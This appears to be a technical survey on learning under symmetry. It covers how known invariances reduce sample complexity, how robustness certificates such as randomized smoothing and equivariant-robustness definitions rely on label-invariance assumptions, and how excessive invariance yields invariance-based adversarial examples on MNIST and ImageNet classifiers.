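Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, replace the VC dimension with the largest number of inputs from separate orbits that H can label in every possible way while giving each orbit a single label. If some classifier in H correctly labels the data and all their transformed copies, the number of examples needed is roughly this measure divided by the permitted error. If H contains every possible labelling of a circle, its VC dimension is infinite, but with rotations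 as the known group, the measure is 1 because the whole circle is a single orbit.

Data augmentation, which adds transformed copies to the training set, does not always achieve this optimum, because it uses the invariance of the training inputs but not of the test input. It can do harm when no classifier in H labels all the copies correctly. In an example from Shao and colleagues, land birds are photographed on land and water birds on water, and the learner can judge only by the background. A few original photographs are enough to learn which background goes with which kind of bird. Once augmentation adds a copy of each bird on the other background with the same label, no rule based on the background fits all the photographs, and a learner that can't tell originals from copies may need far more data.

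For kernel regression, which predicts a number by weighting the training examples with a kernel, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, derive the saving up to constant factors. With n examples, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\, \mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)},$$

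where σ² is the variance of the noise, M/G is the space of orbits, d is its dimension, and s measures how smooth the target function is. A finite group of |G| transformations divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying n by |G|. With the four quarter-turns, 1,000 examples are worth 4,000. For s = 2 and d = 2 the exponent is ⅔, so this lowers the error by about 60%.

An infinite group can also lower the dimension. Suppose the inputs are points on a globe and the target doesn't change when the globe turns on its axis. The target then depends only on latitude, so d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2 and n = 10,000 examples, the factor that depends on n falls from about 0.0022 to 0.0006.

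The full factor of |G| is a best case. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that the gain approaches |G| only as the number of examples grows. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) shows that, in covariance estimation, the gain depends on how strongly the errors at different points of an orbit are correlated. Averaging four independent estimates divides the variance by 4, but by only 1.6 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

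Experimental evidence for the predicted factor is weak. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, trained small networks to classify points in the plane whose labels repeat under n rotations, with n between 1 and 12. If the theory is right, the ratio of the examples an ordinary network needs to those an invariant one needs should grow in proportion to n, giving a slope of 1 on a log-log plot. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more conservative of two confidence intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more finely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82. The experiment doesn't establish that the saving in examples grows with n.

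An exactly invariant model can also take a lot of computation, since averaging over a group means evaluating the model on every transformed copy of the input. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) proves that exact symmetry can require a number of queries proportional to the group's size, |G|, while approximate symmetry needs a number proportional to log |G|. For the reorderings of ten objects, |G| is 3,628,800 and its base-2 logarithm is about 22. But on the spheres, a model must be exactly invariant to avoid the bound on the distance to the nearest error.

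*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full average for regression with a fixed set of r basis functions. Each function is then a list of r coefficients, and invariance under one transformation is a set of linear equations in those coefficients. The algorithm draws transformations at random and keeps those that rule out further functions. Each kept transformation lowers the dimension of the remaining space by at least one, so the algorithm keeps at most r. With high probability, the remaining functions are invariant under the whole group, even if the group is infinite.

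### When nobody names the transformations

All these savings require the learner to know the transformations. Shao and colleagues prove that for any H there is a group that gives no advantage to a learner who isn't told what it is. For example, suppose H can label 20 inputs in every possible way, and a hidden group divides them into two orbits, one for each label. A learner who knows the group needs one labelled example from each orbit, while one who doesn't can only guess the label of every input it hasn't seen. Knowing this group is almost the same as knowing the labels, as with the unrestricted 𝒯 in the theorem.

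A list of candidate transformations is more useful, even if some turn out to be unsuitable. Montasser and colleagues describe three classifiers that all have 49% error under one transformation on the list. Their worst error is the same, so a learner that minimises worst error may choose one that has 49% error under the other two transformations as well. Montasser and colleagues propose choosing the classifier with low error under as many transformations as possible, which here has 1% error under two of the three.

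Soleymani and colleagues can recover an unknown symmetry group if it is a large subgroup of a known finite group. Their algorithm picks random members of the known group and fits the data with and without invariance to each one. It keeps a member if requiring the invariance doesn't noticeably raise the error on held-out data. If the hidden subgroup contains a quarter of the known group, about one random pick in four belongs to it, and a modest number of such picks generates the whole subgroup. The guarantee also requires the target function to be typical of the functions with that symmetry. Otherwise it might be almost invariant under several subgroups, and the right one could not be identified from the data.

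## What invariances do the robustness certificates in use assume?

Most certificates in use prove a small invariance, which is that the model's prediction stays the same throughout a region around one input. They don't require the model to have any invariance beforehand. Concluding that the prediction is also correct throughout that region requires assuming that the true label stays the same there too.

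Write f for the model, y for the true labelling, and B for the region around an input x. The two statements are

$$\underbrace{f(x') = f(x)}_{\text{proved}} \quad \text{and} \quad \underbrace{y(x') = y(x)}_{\text{assumed}} \qquad \text{for every } x' \in B.$$

If a model is right at x, and neither its prediction nor the true label changes within distance r of x, then the model is right everywhere within that distance. Certified accuracy assumes that the true label doesn't change. A model with 70% certified accuracy at radius r has at least 70% accuracy under every attack within r, provided that no true label changes within that distance.

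Gal and Smith's theorem puts its invariance assumption on the model, while these certificates put theirs on the task.

### Randomized smoothing

The most widely applicable certificate comes from a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often under Gaussian noise:

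$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left[f(x + u) = c\right], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input within a straight-line distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

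The proof considers the worst f that would produce the same vote. An attacker who moves x also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The move does the most damage if the 10% of copies labelled "dog" all lie in the direction of the move, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to it. That boundary is 0.64 from x. Moving x 0.3 towards it cuts the share of "cat" votes from 90% to 75%, and the share reaches 50% only after a move of 0.64. Any other f loses votes more slowly. Because this worst case is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

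The exact probabilities can't be computed for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. If 90,000 are classified as "cat", p_A is at least 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks slightly to 0.63. If the lower bound on p_A is one half or less, the procedure abstains. An attacker can exploit this by moving the input close to the edge of the certified ball, where the vote is nearly even and a sampled prediction is often "don't know".

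The theorem assumes nothing about f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which builds on this certificate, notes that the method therefore works for any classifier without modification. That includes a constant classifier, which has p_A = 1 and an infinite radius. In practice, the number of samples limits the provable radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, it is only 3.81σ, or about 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

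A useful classifier must recognise the picture through noise far larger than the perturbations the certificate covers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 194, roughly 300 times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues therefore train f on noisy images. They obtained the following results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the best noise level for each radius.

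| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value across its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each. It's hard to turn a photograph of one object into a photograph of another with changes this small, so the constant-label assumption is reasonable here.

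### Rotations, shifts and changes of brightness

*Position* describes the guarantee of randomized smoothing as invariance under additive perturbations. Many harmless changes are too large for this guarantee to cover. Brightening every value of the 224-by-224 photograph by a quarter of its range moves the picture a distance of 97, far beyond any radius in the table. Networks do fail on such changes. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

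They certify a range of transformations instead of a ball of pixel changes. Write T_a for a transformation with parameter a, such as an angle or a change in brightness. The certificate then has the form

$$g(T_a(x)) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } a \in S,$$

where S is the permitted range. The smoothed classifier g now takes its vote over randomly transformed copies of the input.

The proof is easiest when parameters add up, so that applying T_a and then T_b is the same as applying T_{a+b}. The argument about the moving cloud then applies to the parameter instead of the pixels. If the random brightness changes have σ = 0.2 and f labels 90% of the copies "cat", the prediction is stable under every brightness change smaller than 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.256. Blurs also add up, as do shifts if a mirror image of the picture fills the gap at the edge. If the gap is black, shifts don't add up, but there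 are finitely many, so a computer can try each one.

Rotating a pixel image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30, because each rotation interpolates between pixel values. Li and colleagues solve this by going back to adding noise to the pixels. They rotate the image by many sample angles, compute an ordinary smoothing radius at each, and check that every rotation in between falls within the radius around one of the samples. Suppose each radius is 0.64 and rotating by one degree moves the image by at most 10. Each sample then covers 0.064 degrees on either side, so a range of ±30 degrees takes 469 samples. They certified that 30.4% of ImageNet test images are classified correctly at every angle within ±30 degrees.

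Smoothing certificates hold with high probability. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues wanted certainty in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) because they were certifying a system that detects runways for landing aircraft. Their tool, Super-DeepG, treats each pixel's value as a function of the angle and encloses it between two straight lines. It fits the lines to the values at a few sample angles, then uses a Lipschitz constant to move them far enough apart to enclose the values at all other angles. A verifier passes these bounds through the network and checks that the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. Dividing the range of angles into narrower intervals makes the bounds tighter.

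| Images | Range of rotation | Interval | Accuracy without rotation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% |
| MNIST | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 0.08° | 26% | 13% |

The first two rows describe the same network and the same 100 digits. The network was stable on the extra 12% of digits in both rows, but the wider intervals were too coarse to prove it. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the network in that row was specially trained for certification against rotations.

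Schuchardt and colleagues point out that this line of work assumes the transformations don't change the true label. Li and colleagues justify the assumption with the example of a car, which is still a car when the image is rotated by 10 degrees. The designer expresses the assumption by choosing a range, such as ±30 degrees for digits. These certificates usually don't cover other kinds of change, so a proof for rotations may not hold for a rotated image with camera noise.

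### Starting from a model that is already invariant

A model that is rotation-invariant by construction does not need to be certified angle by angle. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses a model's invariance to enlarge an ordinary certificate. If a model f is constant on a region B and invariant under a group of transformations, any input that a transformation in the group moves into B gets the same label as the inputs in B. The certificate therefore extends to the whole orbit of every point in B.

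The inputs here are point clouds, which are lists of points in space such as a laser scanner produces. Smoothing with Gaussian noise preserves invariance under rotations, reflections and shifts of the cloud, because the noise spreads equally in all directions. It also preserves invariance under reordering the points. The smoothed classifier therefore has the symmetry the argument needs.

For shifts, the enlarged region has a simple formula. Let Δ be the list of displacements of all the points, and subtract their average Δ̄ from each. The prediction is stable if what remains has a length below r:

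$$\lVert \Delta - \bar{\Delta} \rVert < r.$$

In a cloud of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 0), moving both points 5 units to the right changes the cloud by about 7.07 in Euclidean distance, but subtracting the average displacement leaves zero. If only the second point moves right, by 0.4, the average displacement is 0.2. Subtracting it leaves displacements of −0.2 and 0.2, which have a combined Euclidean length of about 0.28.

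Schuchardt and Günnemann perturbed point clouds by a random amount of size 0.1, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, and smoothed with σ = 0.1. At a rotation of 2 degrees, the ordinary certificate covered almost none of the clouds, while the share covered by the invariance-aware certificate hardly depended on the angle. The ordinary certificate failed because an average MNIST cloud has a norm of 10.67, so rotating it by 2 degrees moves it by about 0.37. This exceeds the maximum radius of about 0.32 that any ordinary smoothing certificate can reach with σ = 0.1 and the 10,000 samples they used.

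Knowing that f is invariant might permit an even larger region. The ordinary radius is the best possible because some f with a flat boundary would change its answer just beyond it, but that f may not be invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore derived the worst case among only invariant classifiers. For shifts, this gives the same region as before. For rotations, the region is strictly larger, and the gain can be substantial for very small clouds. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and a cloud of length 0.01, the tighter certificate covers a rescaling of size 0.73 instead of 0.4. The gain shrinks as the cloud grows relative to the noise. In their tests with rotated MNIST and ModelNet40 clouds, the tighter certificate covered no sample that the looser one missed.

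All this depends on exact invariance. Their classifiers achieve it by centring each point cloud, finding its main axes, and averaging the network's output over all the poses those axes allow. Schuchardt and Günnemann leave ordinary pixel images for future work, and Schuchardt and colleagues warn that interpolation can break the symmetry of a model that is symmetric in principle.

The enlarged certificate still proves only that the model gives the same answer throughout the larger region. Schuchardt and colleagues observe that the earlier paper did not discuss whether this is desirable or how it relates to the invariances of the task.

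### Measuring distance in a task with symmetry

Schuchardt and colleagues therefore begin by assuming that the task's true function y is equivariant under a known group G, and then ask what counts as a small change to the input.

Ordinary distance is a poor way to answer this question. A computer stores the two-point cloud as a table with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Swapping the rows leaves the points the same but changes each row by 1, so the ordinary distance between the two tables is √(1² + 1²) = √2. A certificate with radius 1 wouldn't cover the swap. One with radius 1.5 would, but it would also cover the cloud with both points at (0, 0), which may be a different object.

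They place three requirements on a better distance d̂, given an ordinary distance d:

1. All symmetric versions of x′ are equally far from x, so d̂(x, g·x′) = d̂(x, x′) for every g in G.
2. Inputs that were close stay close, so d̂(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x′).
3. Among all functions that meet the first two requirements, d̂ is the largest. Without this, a function that is zero everywhere would qualify.

Exactly one function meets all three:

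$$\hat{d}(x, x') = \min_{g \in G}\, d(x, g \cdot x').$$

For every g in G, d̂(x, x′) = d̂(x, g·x′) by the first requirement, and d̂(x, g·x′) ≤ d(x, g·x′) by the second. So d̂(x, x′) can't exceed the minimum of d(x, g·x′) over g. This minimum meets the first requirement because replacing x′ with a symmetric version leaves the set of candidates unchanged, and it meets the second because G contains the identity. It is therefore the largest function allowed.

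The new distance is what remains after aligning x′ with x as well as the symmetries permit, so the size of a perturbation depends on the choice of group. Swapping the rows of the two-point cloud now gives a distance of 0. If the second point also moves from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the ordinary distance is √(1.1² + 1²), or 1.49, but the new distance is only 0.1. If the group includes shifts as well as swaps, the new distance falls to 0.07, because centring the longer cloud on the original leaves each end off by 0.05.

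For graphs, the group contains all renumberings of the nodes. If the ordinary distance counts changed edges, the new distance is the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of edge additions and deletions that makes two graphs identical except for their numbering.

### Robustness when the answer should change

The output needs similar care, because some correct answers, such as the forces on a molecule, turn with the input. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore undo the transformation before comparing predictions. A prediction f(x) is equivariant-robust, with perturbation radius r and output tolerance δ, if

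$$d_{\text{out}}\left(f(x),\; g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x')\right) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le r.$$

The attacker may first perturb x by up to r and then apply any transformation g in the group. It is important to undo g itself before comparing the two predictions. If one used the best possible alignment of the predictions instead, a model that rotated its predicted forces by an arbitrary angle would also pass.

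With r = 0, the definition only limits how far the model departs from exact equivariance around x. If G contains only the identity, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness. For classification, d_out is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, δ is 0, and G leaves labels unchanged.

Checking the definition directly looks hopeless, since even deciding whether a graph edit distance is below a given number is NP-hard. A proposition in the same paper avoids this. It states that if f is equivariant under G, a prediction is equivariant-robust exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense, with the same r and δ. The proof takes one line. Because f is equivariant,

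$$g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x') = g^{-1} \cdot g \cdot f(x') = f(x').$$

The quantity in the definition is therefore d_out(f(x), f(x′)), whatever g is. Ordinary robustness is the requirement that this quantity be at most δ for every x′ within distance r of x.

So a developer who knows the task's symmetries can build them into the model and then use any existing certificate. If a classifier ignores the order of points and has an ordinary certificate with radius 0.2 for the two-point cloud, that certificate also covers the swapped and stretched cloud, even though it is 1.49 away in ordinary distance. For a classifier without the symmetry, the ordinary certificate covers only the case where g is the identity. Such a classifier could label the cloud "chair" in one order and "table" in another, and it would then fail the new definition even at r = 0.

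When the certificate comes from smoothing, the noise and the method of combining the noisy outputs must preserve the symmetry too. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction preserves rotations, shifts and reorderings, but noise along only one axis would not preserve rotations. For predictions such as forces, where a majority vote is unsuitable, Schuchardt and colleagues use center smoothing, which returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

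### Tests on shapes, molecules and graphs

Their first experiment used ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes, with 1,024 points per object. They smoothed two networks that ignore the order of the points, PointNet and DGCNN. With σ = 0.05, PointNet classified 88% of the test objects correctly and DGCNN 90.4%. With σ = 0.25, accuracy fell to 75.5% and 79.9%, but the certificates covered larger perturbations, up to 0.8 after matching the points. This is the largest perturbation that 10,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.25, so a constant classifier would reach it too.

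A certificate that analyses a particular network can do better. Schuchardt and colleagues cite 3DVerifier, a tool built for PointNet. It proved robustness to ordinary perturbations of size 0.959 on average. Because PointNet ignores the order of points, the proposition extends this guarantee to every reordering.

The second experiment tested predictions of the forces on a molecule's atoms. The MD17 dataset contains many spatial arrangements of each of eight molecules. After training on 1,000 arrangements per molecule, the network DimeNet++ had average errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average provable limit on the change in the predicted forces was between 2 and 13 times smaller than these errors. Two femtometres is one fifty-thousandth of an ångström, and chemical bonds are about an ångström long. Schuchardt and colleagues present the result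 mainly as protection against measurement errors and errors from earlier steps of a simulation, rather than against an attacker.

Two other networks, SphereNet and SchNet, both respect the symmetries of the task, but their average provable limits differ widely. The limits were between 0.35 and 1.61 for SphereNet and between 0.04 and 0.12 for SchNet, although SphereNet had lower test errors (0.45 to 1.4, against 0.51 to 1.89). Equivariance extends a guarantee to rotated molecules, but it doesn't make the network's output change slowly when an atom moves.

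A third experiment shows how much the result depends on the way distance is measured. In Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, each paper has a list of attributes, and a model predicts its topic. At an edit distance of 25, certified accuracy was 6.6% when each added or deleted attribute counted as 1. It rose to 23.4% when each addition counted as 4, because the attacker could then make at most 6 additions instead of 25.

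### Useless models that still pass

The definition of equivariant robustness compares a model's predictions only with one another, not with the ground truth. Constant classifiers and models that always abstain therefore still satisfy the definition at every radius, as they do under ordinary stability.

For forces, the definition excludes most constant answers. Suppose a model always predicts a force of length 1 to the right. Turn the molecule by 180 degrees, and the model still predicts a force to the right. After undoing the turn, that force points to the left, so the two predictions differ by 2. But a prediction of zero force on every atom remains zero under any rotation:

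$$g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x') = g^{-1} \cdot 0 = 0 = f(x).$$

The all-zero model therefore passes with δ = 0 at every radius, a better robustness result than any network in the MD17 experiment achieved. Only its test error, which equals the average strength of the true forces, shows that it is useless.

The experiments therefore need accuracy figures alongside the certificates, because a network that has learned nothing could also have a small certified limit.

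### Recent certificates that use symmetry

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) applies the same idea to CLEVER, a method that estimates a safe radius from the gap between the two highest scores and a local Lipschitz constant. For a network with the right symmetry, both quantities are constant over an orbit, so the radius is too. The paper concludes that equivariant networks have tighter and more reliable bounds. The symmetry makes the bounds consistent, but it doesn't make them larger, because a network could have the same tiny radius at every point of the orbit.

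*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) uses symmetry to reduce the test data needed for a guarantee. A world model predicts the results of a series of actions, such as a robot's, and its trust horizon is the number of steps for which its predictions are reliable. The method estimates this horizon from test data so that it is valid with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the data come from only some orientations, the guarantee normally holds only for those. With an equivariant model, the true and estimated horizons are both constant along each orbit (the set of all orientations of a given situation), so an estimate that is valid in one orientation is valid in all of them, and the 90% guarantee extends to every orientation.

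According to the paper, the guarantee covers only transformations that both the physics and the robot's actions respect, such as turning the whole scene about a vertical axis. For objects on a table, gravity and contact with the surface rule out most three-dimensional rotations, since a cup turned upside down behaves differently.

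## What happens when the model's invariances differ from the task's?

A model has too little invariance if its answer changes under a transformation that preserves the true label, and too much if its answer stays the same when the true label changes.

Too little invariance reduces accuracy or coverage. If a model labels a photograph correctly but its output changes when the photograph is shifted slightly, it either mislabels the shifted copy or abstains on it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* that neural networks can be sensitive to natural shifts and rotations that human vision ignores. The ImageNet classifier that failed under random brightness changes had the same kind of problem.

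Too much invariance makes errors unavoidable. Suppose a digit classifier ignores all rotations, and every 6 turned upside down is a perfect 9. The classifier must give both the same label, so if 6s and 9s are equally common, it labels at most half of them correctly. If all ten digits are equally common, its overall accuracy can't exceed 90%.

Abstention doesn't prevent this error. A Gaussian process with a fully rotation-invariant kernel treats the 6 and the 9 as the same input. If the training set contains the 6 but not the 9, the variance at the 9 is zero, so the model confidently classifies it as a 6. Gal and Smith's conditions would rule this flaw out, but a real network with the wrong symmetry built in doesn't meet those conditions.

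### The origin of the idea

Early research on adversarial examples concentrated on models that are too sensitive to irrelevant changes in their input. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks also ignore changes that should affect their output. They built an invertible network, one whose final list of numbers is enough to reconstruct the whole image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and only those determine the label.

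They then combined the class scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked much like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard network, ResNet-18. A similar attack on another standard network, ResNet-152, produced images with nearly identical scores but completely different content.

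They also tested classification of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. A network with 100% accuracy still had planes through the data in which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. The network was therefore invariant to the radius in those planes, although only the radius determines the label.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using all the evidence. For example, if every cat in the training set has both whiskers and pointed ears, a network can succeed using only the ears. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and training the network to make that classifier fail. The information about the label then has to go into the class scores.

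Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the problem also occurs when the size of the perturbation is limited. Classifiers trained to resist such perturbations were more vulnerable to the problem than undefended ones.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the definitions that later work uses. Let f be the model and y the true labelling, meaning the label that people would give. Start with an input x that the model labels correctly, and let x′ be an input within distance r of it. Then x′ is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if

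$$f(x') \neq f(x),$$

and an invariance-based adversarial example if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{but} \quad y(x') \neq y(x).$$

In the second definition, x′ must also be recognisable as a member of some class, so a smudge doesn't count. Without the limit r, any ordinary 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would be an invariance-based adversarial example for every correctly labelled 3.

A sensitivity-based example is defined without reference to the true label of x′, on the assumption that no change within r alters that label. When this assumption is true, there are no invariance-based examples within r.

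Let r\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class, and let x₂ be the result of that change. If a model is right at x and stable within a radius r of at least r\*(x), then

$$f(x_2) = f(x) = y(x) \neq y(x_2),$$

so the model is wrong at x₂. With a smaller r, stability doesn't force this error, but it also doesn't protect against harmless changes larger than r. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from ImageNet. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by a straight-line distance of 19, and so does random noise that people barely notice. A radius below 19 leaves out the noise, and a radius of 19 or more includes the pineapple.

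The argument shows only that stability within a ball can't rule out both kinds of error when the distance doesn't match the task. They call this a fundamental tradeoff, but it doesn't force every classifier to make errors, since the true labelling never gives a wrong label. If r is at least r\*(x), x₂ still counts as a sensitivity-based adversarial example for the true labelling under the definition above, because the label changes there, as it should.

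A distance matches the task if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Pixel distance is far from this. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* reports that giving each test image the label of its closest training image correctly labels only 78.85% of Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a matching distance is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance, one stored example per class would be enough to classify any input, because the closest example would always have the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields a matching distance, defined as 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise. Finding Gal and Smith's unrestricted set of label-preserving maps is just as hard.

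### Changing the digit inside the certified radius

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, which in 2020 was the only image dataset on which models withstood large perturbations. For each of 100 random test digits, a program took the training digits with other labels and rotated them by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, sheared them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%. It then looked for the transformed digit closest to the test digit.

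One version of the attack limited the number of changed pixels. It grouped the differences between the two digits into clusters and tried every combination of clusters. It then picked the best result using a generative model, which estimates how much an image looks like a real digit of a given class. The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. The other version shifted the brightness of every pixel towards that of a digit of a chosen class by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand within the same kinds of limit.

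Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. All labellers gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

| Limit on the change | Made by | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
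| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

The next table shows how often six models agreed with the people on the program's successful images. An asterisk marks changes that the model's defence wasn't designed to withstand.

| Model | Few pixels changed | 0.3 per pixel | 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse defence against few-pixel changes | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
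| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.3 per pixel | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, straight-line distance 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Binary-ABS had 60% accuracy against the original labels under ordinary attacks of 0.4 per pixel, but agreed with people on only 8% of these images. The samples are small, as the 21% and 37% figures each come from only 100 images. The undefended network also disagreed with people on two thirds of the images at 0.3, so defences made an existing problem worse.

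Adversarial training at different radii showed the same pattern. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. The intended robustness did not extend beyond the training radius. A network trained at 0.3 had 92% accuracy under ordinary attacks of that size but 7% under attacks of 0.4. But the excess invariance did extend further, and a network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance-based attacks of 0.3 or more.

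### A certificate can prove an error

One model in the study had a certified accuracy of 87% at r = 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, its label matched the original label 96% of the time and people's label 63% of the time. On the 50 images edited by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

These two figures, 100 − 37 and 100 − 88, are the shares of images that people had not given a new label. This would be expected of any model certified at this radius, because the certificate rules out a change of answer. If the hand-edited images are typical, at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of test digits have both a certificate and a recognisable digit of another class within the certified radius. For each of them, the certificate proves that the model gives a wrong answer somewhere within that radius.

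The proof is correct, but certified accuracy also assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, and here it doesn't. A larger radius still usually counts as a better result, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* repeats the convention that it indicates stronger robustness.

### Overly robust features

A model can be this insensitive and still have high test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the label well in a dataset and withstand large perturbations but don't determine the label for people.

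Their mathematical example has two classes, z = 1 and z = −1. One feature, x₁, always equals z/2 and defines the true label. Another, x₂, is either 1 or −1 and is nearly unrelated to the class in the real world. But people who collect datasets tend to leave out unusual inputs, which can strengthen accidental patterns. Suppose x₂ matches z for 99% of the inputs in the dataset.

A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ then has 99% accuracy, even if an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.99, because such a change can't flip the sign of x₂. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, which changes the true label. The attacker can therefore make this classifier wrong on every input, and an evaluation that uses the dataset's labels would never detect these errors.

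In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature of this kind. It helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but people don't recognise an 8 by its amount of ink. MNIST's digits are also centred and straightened, so even an unlimited number of them might not include the altered digits from the attack.

If overly robust features are the cause, training a model to ignore them should help. The researchers trained networks against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit a little and then changed its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often, and high accuracy at large radii became harder to reach, as it should when some of the attacked digits really have changed class. Training for invariance to small rotations and shifts had reduced the networks' incorrect invariance to changes that alter a digit's class, but networks trained at large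 radii still did worse than the undefended network.

### Is a small enough radius safe?

One reply is to use a radius r so small that no true label can change within it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this works if inputs from different classes are always more than 2r apart. The classifier that picks the class with the closest member is then correct and stable within r, because a change of at most r leaves an input within r of its own class and more than r from every other class.

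They measured the smallest distance between differently labelled training images, where distance means the largest change to any pixel value.

| Dataset | Usual r | Closest differently labelled images | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

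The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every usual radius is less than half the distance, so all four are safe by this test.

The MNIST digits show that the test isn't reliable. It permits any radius up to 0.369, and researchers commonly use 0.3. But at 0.3, people gave different labels to 21% of the program's images and 26% of the hand-edited ones. A change of that size can fade some of a 3's strokes and add others in grey, so that people may read it as a 5, even though it can't produce a clean 5. The dataset doesn't contain such grey digits, so the distances between its images don't account for them.

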